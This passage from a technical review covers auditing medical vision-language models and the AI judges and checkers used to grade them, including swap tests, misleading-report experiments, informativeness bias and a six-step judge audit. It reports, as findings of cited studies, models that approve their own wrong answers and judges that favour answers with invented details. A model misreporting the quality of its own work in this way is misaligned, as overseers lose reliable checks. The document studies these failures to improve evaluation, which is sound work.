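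In a further experiment, early versions of the model trained with neither edited images nor unedited pairs scored 0.214 on the colonoscopy test. Edited images alone gave 0.223, unedited pairs alone gave 0.563, and both together gave 0.505. The edited images taught the model to respond to erasures but did not make it better at finding real polyps.

Training may even have introduced a new shortcut. On chest X-rays from a dataset that the team had not used for training, MedScope-4B answered "absent" for all 48 patients with a pneumothorax, while Gemini 4 Argon found the pneumothorax in 30 of them. Few questions in the first stage of training mentioned pneumothorax, and the answer to 80% of those was "absent". The model may have learned to associate the word with that answer, although the low resolution of the test images could also have contributed. After the team added training X-rays from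 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without, the new version found 53 of 100 cases in a new group.

A later model, also trained on unedited images, scored 0.612 on colonoscopy pairs from a new hospital. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.526, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the fresh external datasets, the later model still reported 22.0% of erased lesions as present, compared with 8.3% for MedScope-4B.

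Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, added an image swap to the training reward. Their model, CORAL, received one point for the correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when software replaced the image with a similar one that had a different label. On 400 questions from four benchmarks, three of which had also supplied training images, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled version fell from 14.0% to 6.0%.

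That second result is weak evidence of better image use, because a model that ignored the image would also score 0% on that measure. CORAL gave the same answer to the real and scrambled images 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8% for the original model. After training, the real image turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but the published figures imply that the share of questions answered correctly only with the real image also fell, from 26.8% to 22.5%.

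The reward may be part of the cause, because any change in the answer increases it, even if both answers are wrong. The substitute's label may also belong to a different question, in which case the correct answer to the original question might not have changed.

### Which test to use

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the answers follow the image? | Same-label and opposite-label swaps | Misleading cues can change along with the disease, and wrong labels lower the score |
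| Do they depend on a particular region? | Cover that region and a matched one | The black rectangle is unfamiliar, and real evidence may lie outside it |
| Do they depend on a visible lesion? | Erase it and make a control edit | Part of the lesion or its secondary signs may remain |
| Can the model distinguish real images with and without the finding? | Unedited images of the same patient | Few datasets have suitable pairs, and other things may change between images |

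A swap test is the easiest test to start with because it requires only image-level labels and the model's answers. This means it works on closed commercial systems, and testers can adapt it for a checker. The replacement images should match the originals in view and in any suspected cue, and testers should report results for each finding separately. Erasures are worth the extra work for focal lesions, provided specialists review the edited images before anyone interprets the score.

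None of these tests isolates the effect of a chest tube. A tester could do so by erasing the tube and leaving the lung untouched, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers. If the model then stops reporting a pneumothorax that is still visible, and a control edit of the same size doesn't have that effect, its original answer depended on the tube.

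## Changing the reports and history that accompany the image

In the swap tests so far, the assistant received little more than an image and a question. In a hospital it may also receive the reason for the scan, earlier reports, a colleague's draft and data from the scanner. A tester can check whether this text overrides the image by replacing one and keeping the other.

### Swapping the report

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, made both swaps with six open models. The team added GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, published in May 2026. That study used 1,000 cases from the MIMIC-CXR archive, half with exactly one of five findings, such as pleural effusion, and half with none. The models judged whether each X-ray was abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray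 with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| Model | Original text and image | Opposite text | Opposite image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

After an image swap, an answer was still scored as correct if it matched the original patient, whose text remained in the prompt. GPT-5's score of 0.82 therefore shows that it kept agreeing with the text, not that it read the new X-ray correctly.

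When given text from the opposite group, GPT-5 and Gemini scored 0.18 and 0.17, almost the same as a model that never used the image. If the text alone leads to the right answer 83% of the time, text from the opposite group should lead to it about 17% of the time. Both models did better than chance on the image alone, so they could read the X-rays to some extent but hardly used them when text was available. MedGemma was a partial exception. It scored 0.81 on the text alone and 0.28 after the text swap, compared with about 0.19 expected if it had ignored the image. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

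The study summarizes such reversals with the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a change to the input:

NFR = answers right before and wrong after / answers right before.

GPT-5 was right on about 830 cases before the text swap and 180 after it. At least 650 answers must have gone from right to wrong, so its NFR, as a share of the originally correct cases, is at least 650/830, or 78%. The published 61.9% can't be correct under this formula. Gemini's published 66.0% is also too low, but it fits the definition in the 2025 paper, which divides by all cases. NFRs from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

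### Old reports and different wording

The same study also included up to five earlier reports in the prompt, alongside the current text and X-ray. GPT-5 wrote these reports, which covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. If the current X-ray was abnormal, the added reports were all normal, and vice versa.

With all five reports, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. The frontier models were evidently good at telling the current report from the old ones. But that doesn't show that they used the image, since they could still follow the current report. The paper calls all the added reports irrelevant, although a radiologist would want to see a previous chest X-ray.

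The researchers also worded the task in four ways, from a plain question to a checklist. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the swap experiment, GPT-5 scored 0.753, MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.420 and Janus-Pro, a small open model, scored 0.046. Results from a single wording may therefore reflect the wording as well as the model.

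### The same image swap with and without a report

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, measured how much a report reduces the image's effect on the model's answers. They put 14 yes-or-no questions to MedGemma-27B about each of 3,199 cases from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients. Thirteen questions were about specific findings, and one asked whether there was any acute finding. They then replaced the X-ray, nearly always with another from the same patient, and asked again. They ran both steps once with the original report in the prompt and once without it.

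When the image was swapped, MedGemma changed its answer 4.26% of the time with the report and 20.94% without it, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 17.7). Three other open models showed differences of 13 to 20 points on a smaller set of questions.

Most of these swaps should not have changed the answer, because the label for the finding in question differed between the two X-rays in only 21% of trials. Without the report, a similar share of answers changed (20.94%), but often not on the trials where the label differed. In a version of the test that didn't ask for a yes or no, the answer changed on 14.9% of trials where the label differed and 17.7% of trials where it stayed the same. So removing the report made MedGemma more sensitive to the image, but not clearly better at reading it.

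Some of the extra answer changes followed visible differences in the images. Without the report, MedGemma changed its answer 37.4% of the time when a separate image classifier indicated that the finding had appeared or disappeared, compared with 12.1% when the classifier indicated no change. For two findings, atelectasis and support devices such as tubes, answers changed less often without the report because MedGemma then answered "yes" to almost everything.

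A long prompt might distract a model from the image whatever it says, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also edited the text. These results come from a version with one question per case:

| Text supplied with the image | Answers changed by the image swap |
|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| One sentence giving the answer | 3.1% |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
| Report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6% |

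One sentence stating the answer reduced the influence of the image far more than a page of neutral prose did. Reversing the sentences about the finding lowered MedGemma's agreement with the original label from 93.1% to 4.3%, even though the model still received the original X-ray.

### Whether the answer was in the text

These results depend on what the text contained. The MIMIC-CXR labels again come from software that reads radiology reports, in this case CheXpert, so a model given the same report has the text used to produce the labels it is scored against.

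| Study | Text supplied | Could the model read the label from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo and colleagues | Radiology reports for chest X-rays; metadata and clinical notes for eye images | Often, though some texts were inconclusive |
| *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* | Described in some places as the radiology report and in others as the indication or history | Usually: the text alone gave up to 83% accuracy |
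| Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues | The full report on the original X-ray | Usually: CheXpert had extracted the labels from this report |

The second study is inconsistent about whether its texts are indications, which give the reason for a scan before anyone has read it, or reports, which give the result. The high text-only accuracy suggests that most of the texts included results.

Labels taken from the reports also make the image look less useful than it is. In the 14-question test, MedGemma's balanced accuracy was 77.0% with the report alone and 71.7% with the report and image. But if the X-ray showed something the radiologist had missed, a model that noticed it would have been marked wrong. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that deferring to an accurate report may be rational.

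### When following the report is rational

Suppose the report is right about a finding with probability *r*, the model's own reading of the image is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the report is right is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)].

In the swap study, GPT-5 scored 0.83 with the text alone and 0.67 with the image alone. Using those scores for *r* and *a* gives 71%, so GPT-5 should have sided with the text. If each source supplies only a yes or a no, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate one. That policy would score 0.83, which is what GPT-5 scored with both the text and the image. Its score fell to 0.18 when every report belonged to the wrong patient, which is rare in practice.

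This is a good defence of the models' average behaviour, but the 0.83 measures agreement with labels that came from reports, so it probably overstates the text's accuracy. An assistant's value also depends on its job. A hospital that wants a second reader to catch mistakes in draft reports gains nothing from one that repeats the draft, however accurate the draft usually is.

A model should also give a report less weight when the report is less reliable. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warned MedGemma that the report might not describe the image and might be wrong. The share of answers that changed when the image was swapped went from 1.22% to 1.50%, a difference within the margin of error. When the swap changed the label for the finding, the answer matched the new image only 8.5% of the time. When allowed to answer "uncertain", the model did so equally often whether or not the image belonged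 to the report. This looks more like a fixed response than a judgement about the evidence, though a vague warning gives little reason to disregard a detailed report.

### Reliable and misleading versions of the same text

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to separating trust from a shortcut. A radiologist confirmed the main finding on each of 240 chest X-rays, overruling the report-derived label in 26 of them, then prepared reliable and misleading versions of up to five kinds of context. The misleading texts all pointed to one plausible but wrong finding. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose from 12 options. For each model, the researchers counted how many correct image-only answers became wrong once they added the context. This is an NFR with the image-only answer as the baseline.

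| Context | Became wrong, reliable version | Became wrong, misleading version | Share of the latter that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Prior X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading reasons for the scan overturned 45.6% of correct answers, but the reliable versions, used as a control, overturned 31.3%, so much of that effect was instability in the models' answers. The gap between misleading and reliable versions was far larger for preliminary notes, and most of the wrong answers matched the finding in the note. Misleading images and arrows also disrupted the models but didn't steer them toward a particular answer.

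The main weakness is that the models could barely do the task from the image alone. Their accuracy was 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing would give 8.3%. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, which almost any added text could overturn. Relying on a colleague's note is also reasonable for a model that reads X-rays this badly. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% from the image alone, 70.8% with a reliable note and 10.8% with a misleading one.

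Lee and colleagues then told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it. With this instruction, misleading notes overturned 41.1% of its answers, down from 76.7%. This result is more encouraging than the one from the warning given to MedGemma, but the researchers did not retest the reliable notes, so GPT-5.5 may have started to ignore all notes.

### A design that separates trust from a shortcut

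A better test would vary the text's reliability and tell the model what it is. For example, if an assistant reads a finding correctly from the image 80% of the time, the notes could be right 95% of the time in one set of cases and 60% in another, and the prompt would state the track record of the notes' author.

| Policy | Accuracy, notes 95% reliable | Accuracy, notes 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
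| Always follow the note | 95% | 60% |
| Always follow the image | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the more reliable source | 95% | 80% |

The first set alone can't distinguish a shortcut from good judgement, and neither can the second set distinguish good judgement from ignoring the notes. A tester needs both, along with four precautions:

- Radiologists who have not seen the text should label the images, or a more accurate scan should supply the answer.
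- The right and wrong notes should match in length, style and confidence, so that only the image and the stated reliability can help.
- The test should include obvious and subtle findings, because a model has more reason to overrule a note when the image is clear.
- The tester should repeat some unchanged prompts to see how many answers change by chance.

More realistic signs of unreliability, such as an old date or another patient's name, could replace the stated track record. None of the studies above combines these elements.

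### Metadata, burned-in text and demographics

Far fewer studies have tested the other information that accompanies an image. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) directly tests metadata, but for quality control rather than diagnosis. Models had to reject pairs of CT series that had missing slices or covered different parts of the body. The researchers then added a one-line summary of the file header, the technical record stored with the scan, which falsely described the pair as complete. They counted how many defects a model had caught from the images but now accepted, and found that decisions depended on how the images and metadata were given to the model. No comparable study appears to have given an assistant a false scanner model or hospital department, the kind of cue that helped older classifiers predict hip fractures.

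Evidence on burned-in text also comes mostly from classifiers. *Dyslexify* (2025) wrote text labels onto skin images and found that the labels could mislead medical versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For assistants, Wang and colleagues identified 65 exam questions where text in the image risked giving away the answer, but they did not compare models' accuracy before and after removing it.

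In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three frontier models that an image was attached when none was, and varied only the patient's age, sex and race. When asked about a "skin mole" with no description of the patient, Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a diagnosis. When the patient was described as a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs, but in none after "mole" was changed to "lesion". GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 runs for a supposed chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave any diagnosis.

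In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field was still filled in. Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a melanoma. Vohra notes that both diseases are more common in the groups concerned, so the experiment can't separate bias from knowledge of prevalence. It also can't show whether demographics would override an image if one were provided.

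Wang and colleagues kept the image and removed or neutralized details such as race, occupation and travel from 302 exam questions. MedGemma-27B often mentioned these details in its explanations, but its answers seldom changed from right to wrong after these edits. GPT-5.4's did so more often. An explanation that mentions the patient's race is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer depends on it. A tester can check this directly by changing only the stated race, preferably for a finding such as a fracture or a misplaced tube, where race should not affect what the image shows.

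## Auditing a judge that chooses between two answers

Many of the tests so far used questions with a fixed answer key. When an assistant answers in free text, developers often use a judge to pick the better of two answers or, in some designs, declare a tie. The usual measure of a judge is how often it agrees with human readers.

To be trustworthy, a judge's verdict must match the clinicians' and must depend on the image whenever the image is needed to choose between the answers. If one answer describes an effusion and the other discusses the wrong organ, a judge can choose correctly from the text alone. But it needs the image if one answer places the effusion on the left and the other on the right. A judge that never uses the image can therefore have respectable average accuracy while guessing on pairs of this second kind, which matter most.

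### Med-RewardBench

Med-RewardBench, which Ding and colleagues released in August 2025, is still the most direct test of judges that receive medical images. The team took questions from five public datasets covering 13 organ systems, kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and had medical professionals vet them. Twelve models wrote answers, and the team drew two at random for each of 1,026 cases. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience then chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

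The team compared 32 models with the doctors. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|
| o1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% |
| Five medical models | 51.3% to 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.1% |
| Always choosing answer A | 51.3% |

GPT-4o's figure is probably a mistake, because its scores for the 13 organ systems average 56.3%. The organ scores also suggest that most models judged about 760 cases rather than 1,026. The paper lists 80 heart cases, for example, but nearly every heart score is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 cases. With 760 cases, random guessing would usually score between 46% and 54%, so the medical models did little better than chance.

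The doctors' choices are an unreliable standard for some of these questions. Ding and colleagues define creativity as offering insightful or innovative interpretations, which is an odd goal for reading a scan and may reward details that the image doesn't support. The doctors were also general practitioners, who don't normally report CT scans or pathology slides, so they may have chosen the better written answer when they couldn't tell which was right. As evidence of consistency, the paper reports that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

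The more serious gap is that the main results include no test without the image, so even o1 might have reached 69% from the text alone. All the models in the table have since been superseded, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest, but nobody appears to have run that test on their successors.

### Newer tests with a reference report

More recent work uses better-qualified annotators, but it mostly gives the evaluator a radiologist's report to compare against. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduced RadPref, a set of 100 cases with two candidate reports each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5 against the reference report. The CRIMSON metric, which uses a language model, matched their preferences more closely than the other metrics tested, and nearly as closely as the radiologists matched one another.

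The choice of model may matter little when the reference is good. *RadMatch* (2026) ran its own report grader with eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On RadPref, seven of the eight had rank correlations with the radiologists between 0.61 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

NeuroJudge, described in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), compares two brain-scan reports in the same way and receives only text. Its instructions allow a candidate report to be more specific than the reference if the extra detail is compatible with the reference. This discourages the judge from rewarding details that contradict the reference, but it could still accept an invented detail that the reference doesn't mention.

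*MedGEN-Bench* (2025) compared scores from Lingshu-32B, a medical vision-language model, with those of three specialist clinicians on 1,000 cases. Their scores for consistency between text and images had a correlation of 0.658 and differed by an average of about one point on a five-point scale. Lingshu scored outputs one at a time, so the result doesn't show how well it would choose between two.

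### What doctors reward

Doctors may also prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose one of two answers and rated both for accuracy and harmlessness. Most questions were text only, though some included heart tracings. The chosen answer was no more accurate than the rejected one in 39.0% of comparisons and no more harmless in 46.0%. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the variation in clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did.

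Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Clinicians rated the two answers equally in most comparisons, and it is reasonable to prefer the clearer of two equally accurate answers. They chose the answer they rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time. The choice may also have influenced the ratings, since the same clinician supplied both.

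Auditors should collect accuracy ratings separately from preferences. Otherwise, a judge that favors longer and more complete answers will appear to share the doctors' judgement.

### Judges that barely use the image

The best evidence on whether judges use images comes from outside medicine. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, used two benchmarks of general images, such as photographs and charts, with human preferences for each pair of answers. They corrected labelling errors in both before starting. Their first measure is the image reliance score:

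image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

For GPT-4o, the score was 66.45 − 65.46 = 0.99 points on one benchmark and 3.20 on the other. The highest score among the six judges was 4.02. Two scores were negative, meaning the judge did slightly better without the image.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, facts or context. In one example, the question is about the name of a park, which isn't visible in the photograph. One answer correctly says so, and the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model had recognized that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly.

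To measure the preference, they had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. Its labels matched people's in 91% and 94% of the samples they checked. They then calculated

informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is right − accuracy when the fuller answer is wrong.

The bias was 59.0 points for GPT-4o on the larger benchmark, where the fuller answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. Writing *a* and *b* for the two accuracies,

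0.68*a* + 0.32*b* = 66.45 and *a* − *b* = 59.0,

which gives *a* = 85.3% and *b* = 26.3%. In other words, GPT-4o chose the fuller answer 85% of the time when it was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. On a balanced set, with the fuller answer wrong in half the pairs, its accuracy would be about 56%.

A judge that always picked the fuller answer would score 68% on the original set. Zou and colleagues tested eight models with ordinary prompting, and all of them scored lower. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. A developer who saw only that score might think the judge was using the images.

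Some preference for detail is rational. If fuller answers are right 68% of the time, a judge that can't interpret the image should favour them, just as an assistant that reads images poorly should favour an accurate report. The examples in which a model answers correctly but judges wrongly suggest that poor image reading doesn't fully explain the bias, but Zou and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They found that the image helped more when the fuller answer was wrong, and that removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. The judges therefore made some use of the images, although the average effect was small.

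### How BIRCH changes the comparison

An obvious remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself first and use that answer as a reference. This made GPT-4o slightly less accurate overall, because it began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out. Zou and colleagues therefore designed BIRCH, which builds a reference from the candidates:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and corrects them. If an answer names a "Boeing 747" but the model of aircraft isn't identifiable, the judge changes this to a commercial airliner and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
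2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps every detail that it considers valid.
3. It compares the two original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The results for GPT-4o on the larger benchmark were:

| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer right | Fuller answer wrong | Balanced set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 55.8% |
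| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 67.7% |

Across eight models and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The first two steps run in a single pass, so judging took about twice as long in the one model the team timed. The gains were generally largest for models with better vision, which makes sense because the quality of the anchor depends on the judge's corrections.

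GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the fuller answer was wrong. BIRCH hasn't been tested on medical images, where it has another weakness. It can redirect a judge to the image, but it can't correct a shortcut in how the judge reads it. For example, a judge that mistakes a chest tube for evidence of a pneumothorax may write the pneumothorax into the anchor and then use that anchor to reject the correct answer.

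### A missing image and a wrong one

Removing the image is also an incomplete test. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) compared the effects of replacing the image with a blank one and with a mismatched one. Four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank and 57% when it was mismatched. For four open-weight judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap, at 90% and 33%.

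A judge that reacts strongly to a blank image but weakly to a wrong one may be responding to the presence of an image rather than to its content. For this reason, the paper does not use Zou's comparison to measure whether a judge relies on the image. The image reliance score also has the same limit as comparisons of assistants with and without the image, because verdicts that the image corrects and verdicts that it makes wrong cancel out.

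Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on 1,804 samples drawn from 29 benchmarks. In the main experiment, each model scored a single answer from 1 to 10, before and after a change to the input. If the score was *y* at first and fell to *z*, the sensitivity to the change was

(*y* − *z*) / (*y* − 1),

or zero if the score didn't fall. A drop from 9 to 5 therefore counts as 0.5, and a drop to the minimum as 1. These are the averages for three of the models, all using extended reasoning:

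| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Average of all models and settings | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

At GPT-5.1's average sensitivity, an answer that first scored 9 would still score about 7.5 with a black image, and about the same if the question was missing too. Gemini 3 Pro was much more sensitive, so a capable judge doesn't necessarily neglect the image. A tester can't predict from a model's general ability whether it will neglect the image.

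In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to an unrelated image (0.905) than to a black one (0.556), the reverse of the pattern in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. The two studies used different data and measures. A tester therefore needs to try both an unrelated image and a black one, on the kind of cases the judge will grade.

Lee and colleagues also asked three models to inspect the question, image and answer in turn before giving a score. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity to a black image rose from 0.111 to 0.372, and its sensitivity to an unrelated image rose from 0.183 to 0.399. But its scores became less stable under harmless changes, such as adjusting the brightness. A better prompt is worth trying, but the judge needs retesting afterwards.

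### Position and length

A judge may favor an answer because it comes first or second (position bias) or because it is longer (length or verbosity bias). Studies of text-only judges disagree about how serious these biases are. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, although people chose it almost exactly half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found an average position bias of only 0.020 in three other Anthropic models, and almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a benchmark of general conversations. It warns that the length result may not hold for other tasks.

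Judges can also differ in the direction of their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer had been lengthened. Three models preferred the longer version, Claude tended to prefer the shorter, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Lee and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with 200 samples, on judges given images. Padding an answer with filler misled five models more than changing the order did.

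Length bias also accounts for part of informativeness bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. The informativeness bias of GPT-4o as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. The remaining bias may not all be due to information, because padding makes an answer repetitive, and a judge that penalizes repetition would also favor the more informative answer.

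When Schwartz and colleagues pooled radiology reports from different patients, the number of errors radiologists found had a rank correlation of 0.546 with the report's length. Complicated scans probably lead to both longer reports and more mistakes. A tester should therefore compare answers about the same image, so that differences in length don't reflect differences in how difficult the cases are.

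### How much carries over to medicine

Published studies of judges on medical images measure how often the judges agree with doctors. None appears to have measured informativeness bias in a medical judge that compares two answers, or how its choices change when the image is missing or wrong. *MM-JudgeBias* includes VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, as its only dedicated medical source, but does not report a separate result for it.

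We can reasonably expect the same problems in medicine, because the judges are the same kinds of model as the assistants that followed a misleading report, and medical images are harder to read than photographs of parks. The size of the effect is much less certain. Most of Zou's models are old, and some newer ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro, respond strongly to a missing image. Neither study settles the question, so a hospital or developer has to audit its chosen judge with the prompt it plans to use.

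### An audit in six steps

The audit needs pairs of answers about the same image, with specialists marking which pairs cannot be judged without the image. It should begin with the tests that take the least effort, since a judge that fails them may not be worth testing further.

1. Swap the positions of the answers. Run every pair in both orders, and repeat some in the same order to see how many verdicts change by chance. A judge that tossed a coin would change half of its verdicts either way. Report which position gains as well as how many verdicts change. Judging in both orders is a good way to measure the bias but may be a poor way to repair it. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately difficult pairs.

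2. Equalize the length. Shorten the longer answer in one version and pad the shorter one in another, without changing any medical claim. If the verdict changes only after padding, the judge may be reacting to the repetition.

3. Remove the image without comment. On pairs that require it, accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays well above that, something in the text is giving the answer away. Count ties and refusals separately from wrong choices.

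4. Swap the image for one that makes the other answer correct. If the answers place an effusion on the left and the right, the new X-ray should show it on the opposite side from the original, and the verdict should reverse. As in the swap tests for assistants, include a control, here another patient with the effusion on the original side.

5. Plant one wrong finding in the more detailed answer. Start with a brief and a detailed answer that are both correct, and change a finding that only the image can refute. Then make a second version with the same error in the brief answer instead. The level of detail stays almost the same while the correct choice reverses. Three imaginary judges might score as follows:

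| Judge | Correct when the brief answer has the error | Correct when the detailed answer has the error | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the detailed answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Uses the image but leans towards detail | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| Uses the image and ignores the amount of detail | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The difference is the informativeness bias, and the average is the accuracy on a balanced set. With 200 pairs in each version, the margin of error on a difference of ten points is about eight points, so a small audit will detect only a large bias.

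The tester can also choose an error that tests for a suspected shortcut. For example, if a patient's lung has re-expanded but the chest tube is still in place, the tester can add a false finding of pneumothorax to the detailed answer. A judge that prefers this answer, but rejects the same error in similar patients without a tube, probably relies on the tube.

A judge checking for left-right errors needs a clear prompt, because the patient's right side appears on the left of a standard chest X-ray. In *MedGround* (2026), a model checking statements about left and right passed 88.95% of them at first and 97.22% after the prompt explained this convention.

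6. Compare the judge with specialists in the relevant type of image. They should choose without seeing the judge's verdict, rate accuracy separately from overall preference, and be able to declare a tie. The report should include their agreement with each other. In *MedKIT* (2026), a text-only study, the correlation between two clinicians' scores was 0.76 on a structured task and 0.62 on an open-ended one, so the same level of agreement from a judge could be poor on one task and good on another. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) offers a workable model. Two radiologists compared pairs of outputs from 50 cases and marked the passages behind their choices, and the researchers calculated agreement between the radiologists in the same way as agreement with the judge. Fifty cases are enough to expose a bad judge, but not to establish that a judge is reliable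 for each finding.

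## Auditing a checker that accepts or rejects an answer

A checker receives only one answer, so it has to identify what would make that answer wrong without the clues that a judge can get from the differences between two answers.

Checking an answer about a medical image is rarely much easier than producing it. An equation may take many steps to solve, but checking a solution only requires putting the number back into the equation. To check the answer "effusion on the left", however, a model has to find the effusion and decide which side it is on, which is the same work that produced the answer. A model that misread the image the first time may well misread it again.

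### Models that approve their own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, including MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question. Then, in a fresh conversation, it received the image, the question and its own answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect.

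The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so their Youden index was about 0.10. By Collot's arithmetic, such a checker would shrink a real ten-point difference between two assistants to one point.

Some of these models may have approved almost everything. To separate leniency from a bias towards their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues gave all six checkers the wrong answers from all six models, 20,394 in total, without revealing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker had written it. For a checker that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the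 low and high ends of that range correspond to accepting 78% and 93% of its own, respectively.

A model might favor its own answers whether or not they are right. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the checkers favored their own answers in both cases, but the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. Gemma-4, with a difference of 26 points, accounts for much of that average. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test, favored its own right and wrong answers about equally, so a general preference for its own answers could explain that ratio. Whether the preference is general or stronger for wrong answers, it makes a model a poor choice to check its own work.

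The problem gets worse when a developer uses the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check and revise for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the checker, and the process corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

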